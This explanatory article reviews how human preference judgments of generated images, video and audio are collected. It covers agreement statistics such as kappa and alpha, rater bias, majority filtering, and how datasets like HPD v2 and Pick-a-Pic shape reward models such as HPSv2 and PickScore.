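# How reliable are human preference judgments of images, video and audio?

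## How media comparisons are collected and how agreement is measured

Human preference judgments of media are people's answers to questions such as which of two images looks better, or how natural a voice sounds on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers of image, video, speech and music generators collect large numbers of these answers to rank competing systems and to train reward models, which score outputs roughly as a person would. Developers then train a generator to raise that score. The people who answer, called raters, may be crowd workers, trained annotators or experts.

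Raters often disagree. One may have made a mistake, or they may have different tastes, and the usual agreement statistics do not distinguish between the two. Raters can also agree for a bad reason, such as both picking the brighter clip without looking at much else. A strong bias that all raters share raises the agreement statistics.

### From two clips to a training label

In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) have three professional annotators independently compare pairs of video clips. For each pair, two generators produce clips of a few seconds from the same prompt, such as "a dog runs along a beach at sunset". Each annotator answers "A wins", "tie" or "B wins" separately for visual quality (the look of the picture, ignoring movement), motion quality, and how well the clip fits the prompt. The annotator also scores each clip from 1 to 5. If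 the three disagree, a reviewer examines the pair and decides the label.

Nine choices therefore become three labels, and the training set does not record whether everyone agreed on a pair at once or a reviewer had to settle it. Liu and colleagues collected 182,000 labelled pairs this way, from 16,000 prompts and 12 generators, and set aside 13,000 for validation.

The reward model takes a clip and its prompt and returns a number, r. The Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between two such numbers into the probability that a rater prefers one clip:

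P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of one gives the higher-scoring item a 73% chance, and a gap of two gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. Liu and colleagues' final version adds a separate probability for ties. If 60% of raters pick A, the best-fitting gap is about 0.4, whether A is slightly better and the other 40% made a mistake or 40% of people really do like B more.

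### Choices, ties and ratings

In the strictest format, raters must choose between two outputs and cannot declare a tie. In *WorldJen*, a comparison of six video generators, Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026) had raters choose A or B and say whether the winner was much, clearly or slightly better. When two videos looked alike, raters had to guess and mark the winner "slightly better". Raters used these grades very differently. One chose "much better" in 5% of comparisons and another in 63%. Inbasekar and colleagues left the grades out of the ranking and used only which video each rater chose.

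Many studies allow a tie. Raters in *VQ-Jarvis* (2026), a video-restoration project, could answer A, B or tie. *WBench* (2026), a benchmark for interactive video models, adds a "discard" option, and *VibeVideoBench* (2026) adds "both bad", which distinguishes two good clips from two bad ones. The preference share depends on how ties are counted. In *Parametric Trajectory Distillation for Few-Step Video Generation* (2026), one video generator got 45 wins, 14 ties and 23 losses against a rival. Its preference share is 63.4% if each tie counts as half a win and 66.2% if ties are dropped.

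In a rating task, each rater scores one output on its own, usually on a five-point scale from "bad" to "excellent". The average across raters is the mean opinion score, and telecommunications engineers built most of their testing on it. Researchers can also convert ratings into comparisons. For *Reward Lightning* (2026), five professional annotators scored each clip from 1 to 3 on motion, fit to the prompt and visual quality, and the clip with the higher weighted score became the winner of its pair.

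It is not settled whether choices or ratings deserve more trust. In *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), raters gave both, and the researchers let the rating override the choice where the two clearly conflicted. Liu and colleagues, however, found evidence in favour of choices. They trained one reward model on their annotators' choices and another on the same annotators' ratings, and the model trained on choices was more accurate at every training set size. They explain that raters can still see a difference between two clips they rated the same. The test may have favoured the model trained on choices, though, because it measured accuracy by how well each model predicted choices.

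Some flaws are hard to notice without a comparison. *Research Related to New Audiovisual Quality Recommendation, 2011* (2011), a review from the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, a US government laboratory, gives colour as an example. A viewer who watches one clip may not notice that its colours are off, because people expect colours to change with the light, but seeing a second version of the same scene reveals the error. The review also describes a format between choice and rating, in which the rater compares the second clip with the first on a seven-step scale from "much worse" to "much better".

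Researchers must also decide how many questions to ask about a pair. *Parametric Trajectory Distillation for Few-Step Video Generation* uses one question about overall preference, and raters weigh picture quality, motion, naturalness and diversity as they see fit, so two careful raters can differ because one cares more about motion. *WBench* uses a separate question for each quality, with a short note on what to look at, ignore and prefer. This leaves less room for taste, provided that raters can judge each quality separately. Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music*, warn that an inexperienced listener asked about "quality" may confuse the artistic quality of a piece with the audio quality of the recording.

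### Looking, listening and remembering

A rater comparing two images can look back and forth between them as often as necessary, and can spend ten seconds on an odd-looking hand. But a video keeps changing while the rater watches it. In the older form of the video task, which Mantiuk describes in lecture slides, the rater watches two clips one after the other and then picks the better one, so they compare the second clip with their memory of the first.

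Many recent studies, including *WBench* and *VQ-Jarvis*, play both clips side by side in sync. Raters in *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (2026) could switch between synchronised and individual playback. With synchronised playback, raters don't have to remember one clip while watching the other, but they must divide their attention and may miss a defect, such as a leg disappearing in one clip while they watch the other. They are more likely to notice such defects if they replay the clips.

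Sound is even harder to compare because listeners can't judge two voices or songs played at once, so they have to compare what is playing now with what played before. One old method is to play A, B, A, B before asking for scores. In a comparison using mobile video, reported in the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' review, this took 41 seconds per judgment, versus 12 for a simple five-step rating. Another method, MUSHRA, is common in audio research and lets listeners replay several versions at will alongside an undamaged reference. It suits tests of compression, but a newly generated song usually has no reference.

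The International Telecommunication Union's main recommendation on such tests, *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023), lists one of these fixes, side-by-side presentation, as an acceptable change to its methods and another, a "watch again" option, as a controversial one. A 2026 edition has replaced it.

Software can make raters wait long enough for a clip to play before they vote. The *WorldJen* interface locked the vote buttons for ten seconds, enough for one full pass of clips that lasted five to eight seconds. Raters may still not watch the clip, so researchers add attention checks, which are items with an obvious answer. In the *WBench* study, 5% of the tasks were attention checks, and the organisers flagged raters who got fewer than 85% of them right. They also shuffled left and right at random for every pair, as most studies do, so that a rater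 who always clicks the left-hand clip adds random error but doesn't favour any system.

### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. With more than two raters, researchers average it over all pairs of raters. The figure is easy to read and easy to overrate, since two people who toss coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the part that chance would produce:

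κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters answered at random, each in their usual proportions. p_e equals the sum, over all possible answers, of the product of the two raters' proportions for that answer.

Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs, agree on 70, and each choose A half the time. Then p_e = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and κ = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

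Kappa depends on how many answers raters can choose from and how often they choose each one. With three equally common answers (A, B, tie), chance agreement is one third, so the same 70% agreement gives a kappa of 0.55. If two raters each call 90% of clips "acceptable", chance agreement is 82%, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between exactly two raters. Fleiss' kappa works for any fixed number of raters per item and estimates chance agreement from all raters' pooled answers. Krippendorff's alpha also works when some raters saw only some items, and on ordered scales it treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend these measures over percent agreement.

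Published agreement values vary widely. The annotators for *Reward Lightning* reached a kappa of 0.68 on a sample of 1,000 pairs. The seven raters in *WorldJen* agreed on 66.9% of choices on average, with an alpha of 0.273. The two studies used different scales, different clips and raters with different training, so the gap is not evidence that one group was more careful.

What does a kappa of 0.4 mean for the labels? An answer needs assumptions. Suppose that every pair has a right answer, that each rater finds it with the same probability q, and that raters err independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

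q² + (1 − q)² = 0.7, so q ≈ 0.82

If each rater is right with probability q, a majority of three is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), which is about 91% here. A majority of five is right about 95% of the time. Under these assumptions, labels can be quite good even when kappa sounds poor, and the way to fix bad labels is to hire more raters.

This interpretation depends entirely on the assumptions, however. If raters never made mistakes, but for every pair 82% of people sincerely preferred one clip and 18% the other, two raters drawn at random would also agree 70% of the time. A majority vote would then override the minority's sincere preference rather than correct errors.

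One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask the same person again. If disagreement came only from random error, raters would disagree with their own earlier answers about as often as with other people's. In *WorldJen*, one rater judged all 750 pairs twice and gave the same answer for 89.7% of them, while agreement between different raters was 66.9%. If that rater is typical, much of the disagreement came from lasting differences in what people like or notice. But this was a single rater, a co-author of the paper, who may have remembered some of the clips.

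### When all raters lean the same way

The worked example can be extended by adding a salient cue, a feature that people notice at once and that sways their judgment of something else. In 30% of the pairs, the worse clip is much brighter, and each rater picks it nine times out of ten. Otherwise, each rater is still right 82% of the time.

| | Two raters agree | Kappa | One rater is right | Majority of three is right |
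|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors only | 70% | 0.40 | 82% | 91% |
| Strong shared pull in 30% of pairs | 74% | 0.47 | 60% | 65% |

Agreement has risen, but accuracy has fallen sharply. Adding raters barely helps. With a thousand raters, the majority would be right in 70% of pairs, and in the other 30% raters would almost unanimously choose the wrong answer. Only a strong pull toward the wrong answer raises agreement, whereas a milder pull that splits raters evenly on the affected pairs lowers it.

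Attention checks catch raters who do not look, but they offer little protection against raters who look and are swayed by brightness. Kraus and Kroll describe a case from research on television violence in which the researchers pushed so hard for agreement between coders that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The coding was reliable, in that different people gave the same answer, but it was not valid, because few viewers would recognise it as a measure of violence.

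Video-quality researchers have a simple model of what goes into a rating, and it shows where a shared bias hides. Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, write each score as a sum:

score = item's quality + rater's bias + rater's inconsistency × random draw

A rater's bias is a constant amount added to their scores, positive if they are lenient and negative if they are severe. Their inconsistency is the standard deviation of the random error in their scores, which follows a normal distribution. For example, if a rater with a bias of +0.4 and an inconsistency of 0.6 repeatedly scored a clip of quality 3.5, the scores would centre on 3.9, and about two thirds would fall between 3.3 and 4.5 before rounding to whole steps.

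Li and colleagues fit the model by alternating between two estimates. They calculate how far each rater's scores are above or below the current quality values, subtract that offset, and average the corrected scores again, weighting each rater by one over their inconsistency squared. A rater who is twice as inconsistent gets a quarter of the weight, so someone who clicks at random loses most of their influence without anyone having to decide whether to exclude them.

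Pérez, Janowski and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective Assessment Experiments That Recruit Few Observers With Repetitions (FOWR)*, add one more term, for items that are hard for any rater to judge. They cite a typical personal bias of 0.34 points on the five-point scale. They also asked people to rate the same 110 short clips ten times, usually days apart, and 20 people finished. Even in the tenth round, each of them changed at least 10% of their scores from the ninth.

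Averaging one person's scores over several rounds raised their correlation with the whole group's scores from about 0.83 to 0.9. More than four or five rounds did not help further, because the variation between rounds had averaged out, leaving the person's own bias. Adding people worked better because personal biases partly cancel. The bias of a group of four was roughly half that of one person.

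Neither method removes a bias that all raters share, and the model cannot detect it. Adding half a point to every item's quality and subtracting half a point from every rater's bias leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Li and colleagues therefore fix the biases to average zero, which assumes that the raters as a group are neutral.

A shift that applies equally to every item doesn't change the ranking, but one that varies between items can. If all raters add 0.3 points to bright clips, correcting each rater's scores by a constant doesn't remove the bias, and the estimated quality of bright clips includes the extra 0.3 points. Pairwise comparison removes a rater's general leniency because it applies to both clips, but it doesn't remove the brightness bonus when only one of the clips is bright.

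### Single items and whole systems

Annotators can agree poorly on single pairs of clips and still produce a stable ranking of the systems being compared. In *WorldJen*, alpha was 0.273, but the 2,696 votes separated six generators into three tiers, with Veo 3.1 Fast and Kling v2.6 Pro at the top and the small Wan 2.1 1.3B well behind at the bottom. Each pair of generators received about 180 votes. Independent errors largely cancel over that many votes, but much less over the three or four cast on a single pair of clips.

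Based on the fitted Bradley–Terry ratings, the best of the six generators should win about 82% of votes against the worst, but only about 56% against the second best. The order within the middle tier was not statistically significant.

Even the tiers are probably a little less certain than the published margins imply. Inbasekar and colleagues calculated the margins by redrawing individual votes at random, which treats the 50 prompts and seven raters as fixed. Three of the raters supplied more than 80% of the votes. When the same researchers had an AI model score the clips and redrew the prompts instead, the margins were about three times as wide.

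Older video research found rankings to be very repeatable. In the experiment behind the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' recommendation, which six laboratories ran in four countries, average scores correlated at 0.97 or more between laboratories once each had at least 24 raters. In *Fix Your Netflix Experiment*, Janowski, Pinson and colleagues draw on 88 comparisons between laboratories and consider it unusual for two laboratories to reach significant but opposite verdicts on more than 0.31% of pairs. Absolute scores are less repeatable, because the meanings of "excellent" and "bad" shift with the range of quality shown and with who is watching. A mean opinion score of 4.1 in one study and 3.8 in another is therefore weak evidence about which system is better.

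Not all of this carries over to generated media. Those tests had two dozen raters per item, while preference datasets often have three. Many of them also covered compression or transmission damage over a wide range of quality, where the worst clips are plainly bad. Two current generators may differ in content, style and movement while both look fine. Agreement between laboratories, like agreement between raters, also doesn't reveal a bias that everyone shares. If one generator tends to make brighter clips and viewers everywhere favour brightness, every laboratory will rate it too high, and extra votes will narrow the margin of error without correcting the bias.

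## Image pairs: how often raters agree

Still images are easier to compare than video or sound, but two trained raters comparing images from similar generators pick the same image only about two times in three. That figure comes from large datasets published in 2023 to train image reward models. The generators are now old, but researchers still use the labels. For example, *FestDPO* (2026), a method for improving fast image generators, uses a dataset of 851,293 pairs from that period.

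### Hired raters and app users

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired raters through a professional annotation company. They trained applicants with a written guide, tested them, and rejected those who agreed poorly with the researchers and with other raters. For each prompt, one rater scored four to nine images from 1 to 7 on fit to the prompt, fidelity (whether things look as they should) and overall satisfaction. The rater then ranked the images by dragging them into five slots, at most two per slot. Inspectors double-checked the work, and the rankings yielded 136,892 pairs.

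The guide has a rule for when the criteria conflict. Fidelity and harmlessness usually outrank fit to the prompt, so a well-drawn unicorn in the wrong setting should normally beat a two-horned one in the right setting. Fit to the prompt comes first if one image matches the prompt clearly better and is only slightly worse otherwise. With this rule, raters decide fewer conflicts by taste, but they still have to judge what counts as "clearly" better or "slightly" worse.

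On 778 pairs from 40 other prompts, two raters agreed 65.3% of the time on average, and two researchers agreed 71.2% of the time. The researchers' figure varied by about 11 points, more than the gap between the two groups, so the gap is weak evidence that expertise helps. If every pair has a right answer and raters err independently, 65.3% agreement means each rater is right about 78% of the time.

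In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected judgments through a public web app instead of hiring raters. Users typed their own prompts, saw two images and chose one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. In a pilot, this format produced better agreement than showing two or four images without a tie option. The version of the dataset used in their experiments has 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users. Each pair has only one judge, the user who wrote the prompt, who had no guide to follow.

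Each pair had only one judge, so the usual agreement rate can't be calculated. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to judge 500 test pairs and compared their answers with the users' choices. An answer earned one point if it matched the user's choice and half a point if only one of the two was a tie. The friends and colleagues scored 68.0 out of 100. Random answers scored 56.8, because answering "tie" always earns at least half a point. The friends and colleagues were therefore only about a quarter of the way from the random score to a perfect one.

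Outside raters disagree with users partly because they are answering a different question. Someone who types "castle at dusk" may have a ruin in mind, and an outsider who picks the prettier, intact castle hasn't made a mistake. The user's label is the better measure of whether that user was satisfied, but it depends on what the user had in mind, which can't be determined from the prompt or the images.

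Kirstain and colleagues' reward model, PickScore, scored 70.5, which they call superhuman. A model can outscore individual people without detecting more in the images than they do, because it predicts what users tend to choose, while each outsider's answer also reflects that person's own tastes and mistakes. For the same reason, a reward model can agree with a rater more often than two raters agree with each other. If each of Xu and colleagues' raters sides with the majority 78% of the time, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single rater equally often. Their actual reward model scored 65.1%.

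*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) treats the differences between Pick-a-Pic users as tastes to be learned. It fits a separate reward to each of the 631 users with the most recorded choices, then tests it on 50 other choices by the same user. This isn't possible with datasets that pool their raters' answers, because they don't show whether the same people dissented each time.

### Agreement and the gap between generators

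The clearest evidence on why agreement varies comes from HPD v2, the dataset behind *Human Preference Score v2* by Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023). They employed 50 raters and 7 checkers, none with special training in art. Applicants ranked 300 groups of images as a test. Those whose answers differed from the checkers' could still be hired if they explained their choices well, so the test did not select only people who agreed with the checkers. Raters ranked images by preference and could consider both fit to the prompt and visual appeal.

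For the test set, ten raters ranked each of 400 groups of images. Each group contained one image from each of nine generators, and 100 groups also contained a real photograph. Wu and colleagues report how often raters agreed for every combination of sources, and the table shows a selection.

| Sources of the two images | Raters agree |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE | 93.1% |
| DALL·E 2 and GLIDE | 91.5% |
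| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and LAFITE | 88.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and DALL·E 2 | 66.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and real photographs | 65.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2 | 62.1% |
| VQGAN+CLIP and FuseDream | 61.6% |

Agreement depends on the gap in quality between the two generators, whatever their overall level. GLIDE and LAFITE were much weaker than the systems they were compared with in the top rows, and almost all raters could see the difference. VQGAN+CLIP and FuseDream were both weak, and raters agreed as little when comparing them as when comparing two strong systems.

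Raters can agree more than 50% of the time even when two generators are equally good overall. Each generator does better on some prompts than on others, so raters may strongly favor one generator on one pair and the other on the next, while the two win equally often overall.

The training labels are less reliable than the test labels because a single rater made each of the 645,090 training comparisons. All the training images come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, DALL·E 2, CogView2 and real photographs. When ten raters judged images from these five sources in the test set, agreement ranged from 62% to 71% and averaged 66%. Under the same assumptions as before, about one training label in five goes against the majority view, and there is no second vote to show which ones.

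As generators become more similar, more comparisons will resemble the lower rows of the table. Obvious failures such as a third arm, on which nearly everyone agrees, become rarer. Disagreements are then more about taste and small details, and each vote is weaker evidence of which generator is better. A preference that all raters share, such as one for stronger colours, also has more influence when two images differ little in other ways. High agreement in a study of older generators is therefore no reason to expect high agreement on current ones.

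### Keeping only the pairs that raters agree on

One way to handle disagreement is to collect many votes per pair and discard the contested pairs. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) did this for HPDv3, a dataset of 1.17 million comparisons that adds images from newer generators and high-quality photographs to the HPD v2 material.

Ma and colleagues used a test to select raters. Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs and agreed on 80% of them. Applicants then had to judge at least 16 of 20 pairs from this set correctly. Someone guessing would pass less than 1% of the time, but someone with slightly different taste, who matched the answer key on 80% of pairs, would still fail more than a third of the time. Some of the agreement among the successful applicants therefore comes from this selection.

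Between 9 and 19 of these raters judged each pair in the main dataset on aesthetics, fit to the prompt and overall coherence. Only pairs with a "confidence level" above 95% went into training. For images from Midjourney, a commercial generator, Ma and colleagues instead used the choices that Midjourney users had made on Discord, so each preference in that part of the dataset comes from one person, as in Pick-a-Pic.

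The filter's strictness depends on what "confidence" means. If it means the share of votes, a pair needs a unanimous vote, because even 18 votes out of 19 is only 94.7%. If it means statistical confidence that the majority did not arise by chance, 14 votes out of 19 are enough. Elsewhere, Ma and colleagues describe the rule as a 90% agreement threshold, which would allow one dissenter among 10 to 19 raters.

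They also report that average "convergence" rose from 59.9% in HPD v2 to 76.5% in HPDv3. The HPD v2 figure is lower than every agreement figure Wu and colleagues published for their test set, so convergence is apparently a different measure. HPDv3 also covers a wider range of quality, and wider gaps in quality raise agreement by themselves, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that raters were more careful.

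The strictest reading, unanimity among nine raters, shows what such a filter does. The next table assumes that raters vote independently.

| Raters who favour the more popular image | Pairs that survive the filter |
|---|---|
| 96% | 69% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 78% | 11% |
| 60% | 1% |

The agreement between raters corresponds to a 96% lean for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, and a 78% lean for two strong generators from 2023. Filtering the pairs removes nearly all random error. With a 78% lean, a single vote goes against the majority view 22% of the time, but for a pair that survives the filter the chance is below one in 50,000. This keeps thousands of mistaken labels out of a reward model's training data.

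Discarding contested pairs leaves mostly pairs with a clear winner, which are the least useful for measuring small differences between good generators. Some of the discarded pairs are near ties, and losing them matters little. Others divide people by taste, such as a photographic image against a painterly one, or set beauty against accuracy. A reward model trained without these pairs has no evidence that opinions differ there. The most serious loss is of pairs with a flaw that only attentive raters notice. If three raters out of ten see that a hand has six fingers, the pair counts as contested and is discarded, although the three were right.

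A filter of this kind also keeps pairs on which all raters make the same mistake. In the earlier worked example, a salient cue led nine in ten raters to choose the worse image in 30% of pairs, and each rater was right 82% of the time on the rest. Requiring nine raters to agree unanimously keeps 39% of the misleading pairs but only 17% of the others, so misleading pairs make up half of the training set instead of 30%. Real datasets contain many easier pairs, which would reduce this effect, but the filter still favours any cue that nearly everyone follows.

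Dropping the pairs that raters disagree on raises automatic judges' scores without improving the judges. In *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), two raters each compared 350 pairs of images, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.60. One automatic judge matched single raters' choices 74.8% of the time. The researchers then dropped the pairs on which the two raters disagreed, which were also hard for the judges. The first judge's match rate rose to 82.4%, and a second judge's rose from 71.3% to 76.7%.

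### Why a kappa of 0.69 may not beat one of 0.41

Agreement depends so much on which images are compared that the same raters can produce very different kappas. If chance agreement is 50%, the HPD v2 figures correspond to kappas from about 0.23 to 0.86, depending only on which two generators made the images.

Agreement also depends on the prompts. Arabzadeh, Diaz and He (2024), in *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation*, showed raters two grids of eight images each. Raters imagined that two designers had sketched ideas for a project presentation, and said whose sketches they would rather show their group. Three raters judged each comparison. Counting only which grid each rater preferred, kappa was 0.56 for short photo captions, 0.62 for long descriptions of photos, and 0.41 for prompts that people had typed into a demo. The generators and the question were the same throughout,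 so the prompts probably explain the difference. Arabzadeh and colleagues suggest that real users more often ask for a mood or a style, which raters judge less uniformly than concrete details, such as whether three cows are standing on grass.

Here too, raters agreed less often when the generators were similar. On the users' prompts, all three raters agreed in 52% of comparisons between two different systems, but in 34% when the grids came from a large and a small version of the same system.

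The kappa of 0.69 comes from *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces Ekphrasis, a benchmark that tests whether language models can invent ideas for pictures. Six language models wrote plans for images, and one image generator turned the plans into images. Raters compared 160 pairs of these images, with three raters per pair, and were unanimous on 74% of the pairs.

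Two features of this study probably raised the agreement. Luo and colleagues chose two language models from the top of their ranking, two from the middle and two from the bottom, so many pairs were uneven. They also removed the 61 images, out of 240, that did not show what the plan described. In 142 of the 147 pairs where a majority of raters preferred one image, that image came from the higher-ranked language model, which suggests that few pairs were close. Their raters also compared ideas drawn by a single generator, whereas Arabzadeh and colleagues' raters weighed sixteen images from two systems. The gap between 0.41 and 0.69 therefore doesn't show that one group of raters was more reliable.

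Other tasks give still higher agreement values. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), raters chose which of two images better matched its caption, and kappa was 0.85. The researchers note that the two images in many pairs were far apart in quality. In *KnowVis* (2026), three trained raters who had passed a qualification test scored generated images from 1 to 5, and alpha was 0.72.

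Comparisons within one study are more informative because fewer things change. Raters in *NegT2IBench* (2026) judged whether statements about a generated image were true. Kappa was 0.73 for affirmative statements and 0.60 for negated ones, such as "the street contains no cars". Even on a question of fact, raters agreed less when they had to establish that something was missing.

### Question format and prompt difficulty

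The most detailed test of question formats for images is *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* by Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024). Raters judged only how well images from four generators fitted their prompts, not how attractive they were. Depending on the format, they rated the overall fit, judged the fit for each word of the prompt, answered short questions about the content, or chose which of two images shown side by side fitted better.

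Raters agreed least when they chose between two images side by side. Alpha was below 0.5 in 6 of 12 comparisons between generators, while the word-by-word format reached 0.66 to 0.82. Narrow questions leave less to interpretation, but the mix of images also affects alpha. When raters judge single images from many prompts, some images are plainly right and others plainly wrong, and this spread raises alpha. Two images from the same prompt often share the same strengths and failures, so raters have to choose based on small differences.

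Some prompts were hard to judge in any format. A rater who doesn't know the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru can't tell whether a picture shows a bottle of it, and people differ on what makes a sculpture "futuristic". Wiles and colleagues identified "reliable prompts", on which raters disagreed relatively little for every generator and every format except the side-by-side one. About half of the prompts from existing datasets qualified, as did nearly three quarters of those written to test specific skills.

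Restricting the side-by-side comparisons to these prompts raised average alpha only from 0.45 to 0.47 in the first set and from 0.49 to 0.54 in the second, so unclear prompts explain a small part of the disagreement. Dropping the unclear prompts made the formats agree more often on which generator was better, but Wiles and colleagues warn that it may leave fewer and easier prompts and remove some that matter.

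A newer study found the opposite, with experts agreeing more when they compared pairs than when they gave ratings. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three genres. The experts first rated every painting from 1 to 5 on qualities such as brush technique and composition. After two days' rest, they compared pairs of the same paintings and could declare a tie. To compare the two formats, Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's ratings into choices on the same pairs. Kappa was 0.373 for the direct choices and 0.306 for the choices derived from ratings.

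Part of the reason is that experts used the scale very differently. One expert's scores averaged 2.30 and another's 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. Choosing between two paintings avoids this problem. The order of the tasks may also have helped, since the experts already knew the paintings when they made their choices.

These results do not contradict *Gecko*. Zhao and colleagues compared choices with broad ratings of artistic quality, while the most reliable formats in *Gecko* were narrow questions about content. The images were also paintings from various periods and styles rather than generated images, so there was no prompt to match and there were no generation errors such as malformed hands. The experts shared an established tradition of criticism. The study is good evidence about how people use a scale, but only indirect evidence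 about how people rate generated images.

The choices took about 108 hours in total, compared with 7 for the ratings. A ranking based on three experts' ratings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the ranking based on all five experts' ratings. A ranking based on one expert's choices had a correlation of 0.86 with the ranking based on all five experts' choices, and took about five times as long as the three experts' ratings. When time is limited, having more raters do a simpler task can produce a more reliable ranking.

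### Stable rankings from uncertain votes

On public voting sites for image generators, visitors compare two images and the site turns their votes into a ranking. The ranking can be stable even when single votes are uncertain, as it was for the video generators in *WorldJen*. If one generator wins 55% of votes against another, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way after 100 independent votes. After 10,000, it is only about 1 point, so the lead is almost certainly not due to chance.

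Kirstain and colleagues similarly used the votes in Pick-a-Pic to calculate Elo ratings, which come from chess and are closely related to the Bradley–Terry model. Zhao and colleagues' study shows the same contrast on a small scale. Its five experts had a kappa of only 0.373 on single pairs, but removing any one of them barely changed the order of the paintings, with an average rank correlation of 0.975.

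As in *WorldJen*, however, the margin of error does not account for the choice of prompts and voters. Wu and colleagues found that 4.7% of the different prompts in Pick-a-Pic occurred more than 50 times each and supplied 34.9% of the examples. A generator that handles those few prompts well gains an advantage that more votes on the same mix of prompts will not remove. In *Gecko*, SDXL had the best average ratings on prompts from existing datasets, while Muse had the best on prompts written to test skills. A ranking that is repeatable on one set of prompts could therefore still be wrong for someone who uses different ones.

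## Colour, brightness and detail in image reward models

People tend to like photographs with somewhat stronger colours than the original, but only up to a point. Reward models trained on people's choices don't reliably reproduce this taste. HPSv2, which Wu and colleagues trained on HPD v2, gives higher scores to bright, vivid, detailed images, while PickScore, trained on Pick-a-Pic, appears to give such images lower scores. A high score from a reward model is therefore weak evidence that people like an image.

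### Colour in photographs

In *Naturalness and image quality*, de Ridder, Blommaert and Fedorovskaya tested how colour affects judgments of photographs of natural scenes. They multiplied the chroma of every pixel (how far its colour is from grey) by a constant, kept its lightness and hue the same, and had ten people rate the results. In an earlier experiment on chroma, *Perceptual Quality of Color Images of Natural Scenes*, Fedorovskaya, Blommaert and de Ridder (1993) found that people generally preferred images that were more colourful than the originals.

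In *Naturalness and Image Quality*, de Ridder (1995) collected separate judgments of preference and naturalness, and found that people preferred more colourful images that they also considered somewhat unnatural. The difference between the two judgments was clearest at the photographs' original lightness and shrank as the images got darker. Raters can therefore choose different images from the same pair when asked which is better and which looks more real, even if they make no mistakes.

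Janssen and Blommaert offer a reason in a theory that *Influence of chroma variations on naturalness and image quality of stereoscopic images* tests. The theory is that an image's quality depends on both how natural it looks and how easily viewers can tell its parts apart. Stronger colours make the parts easier to tell apart without making the scene more natural.

*Human vs Objective Evaluation of Colourisation Performance* (2022) found that small increases in chroma raised people's scores, while larger increases and any decrease lowered them. Kalenova, Toivanen and Bochko found that the best level also depends on the picture, and was close to the original for some scenes and far from it for others.

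*Aesthetics Without Semantics* (2025) found that, among unmodified photographs, the more colourful ones got higher ratings. But when people deliberately made photographs ugly, some drained the colour and others exaggerated it, so the ugly images clustered at low and high saturation. The researchers did not find the link between colour and ratings in AVA, a set of photographs rated by users of a photography website. They suggest that the subjects of the photographs masked it or that amateur photographers have different tastes.

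There is less evidence on sharpness and detail. *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images* compared original photographs with versions of lower sharpness, saturation and contrast. People associated higher saturation with higher quality, but this doesn't show that they would want more sharpness or detail than in the original.

Experiments on single photographs do not show how much colour matters when two generated images also differ in content and errors. Researchers could test this directly by taking pairs that raters had already judged, strengthening the colours of the losing image, and asking new raters to choose. The share of choices that switched would measure how often colour determines which image raters prefer.

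### HPSv2 and PickScore

The evidence on the two reward models comes from image inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had a generator produce 16 candidates for each picture and prompt. A reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates became a training pair. They then trained the generator with direct preference optimisation, which makes outputs like the higher-scoring candidate more probable and outputs like the lower-scoring one less probable. They tried nine reward models on two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill.

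Training with HPSv2 produced images with bright lighting, intricate compositions and vivid colours, while training with PickScore produced dimmer, simpler images with muted colours. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) extended the study in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, where they had GPT-4 score the images on lighting, composition and colour. A higher composition score means a more complex image.

| Generator | Reward model used in training | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
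|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

The colour gap is almost 11 points for BrushNet but only about 1 for FLUX.1 Fill. A second AI judge, Qwen3-VL, ranked the reward models in the same order, but with smaller gaps of 3.0 and 0.3 points. The evidence for a difference therefore comes mostly from BrushNet. The comparison also leaves out the generators as they were before training, so it shows that PickScore leads to less vivid images than HPSv2, but not that PickScore makes a generator's images more muted than they were.

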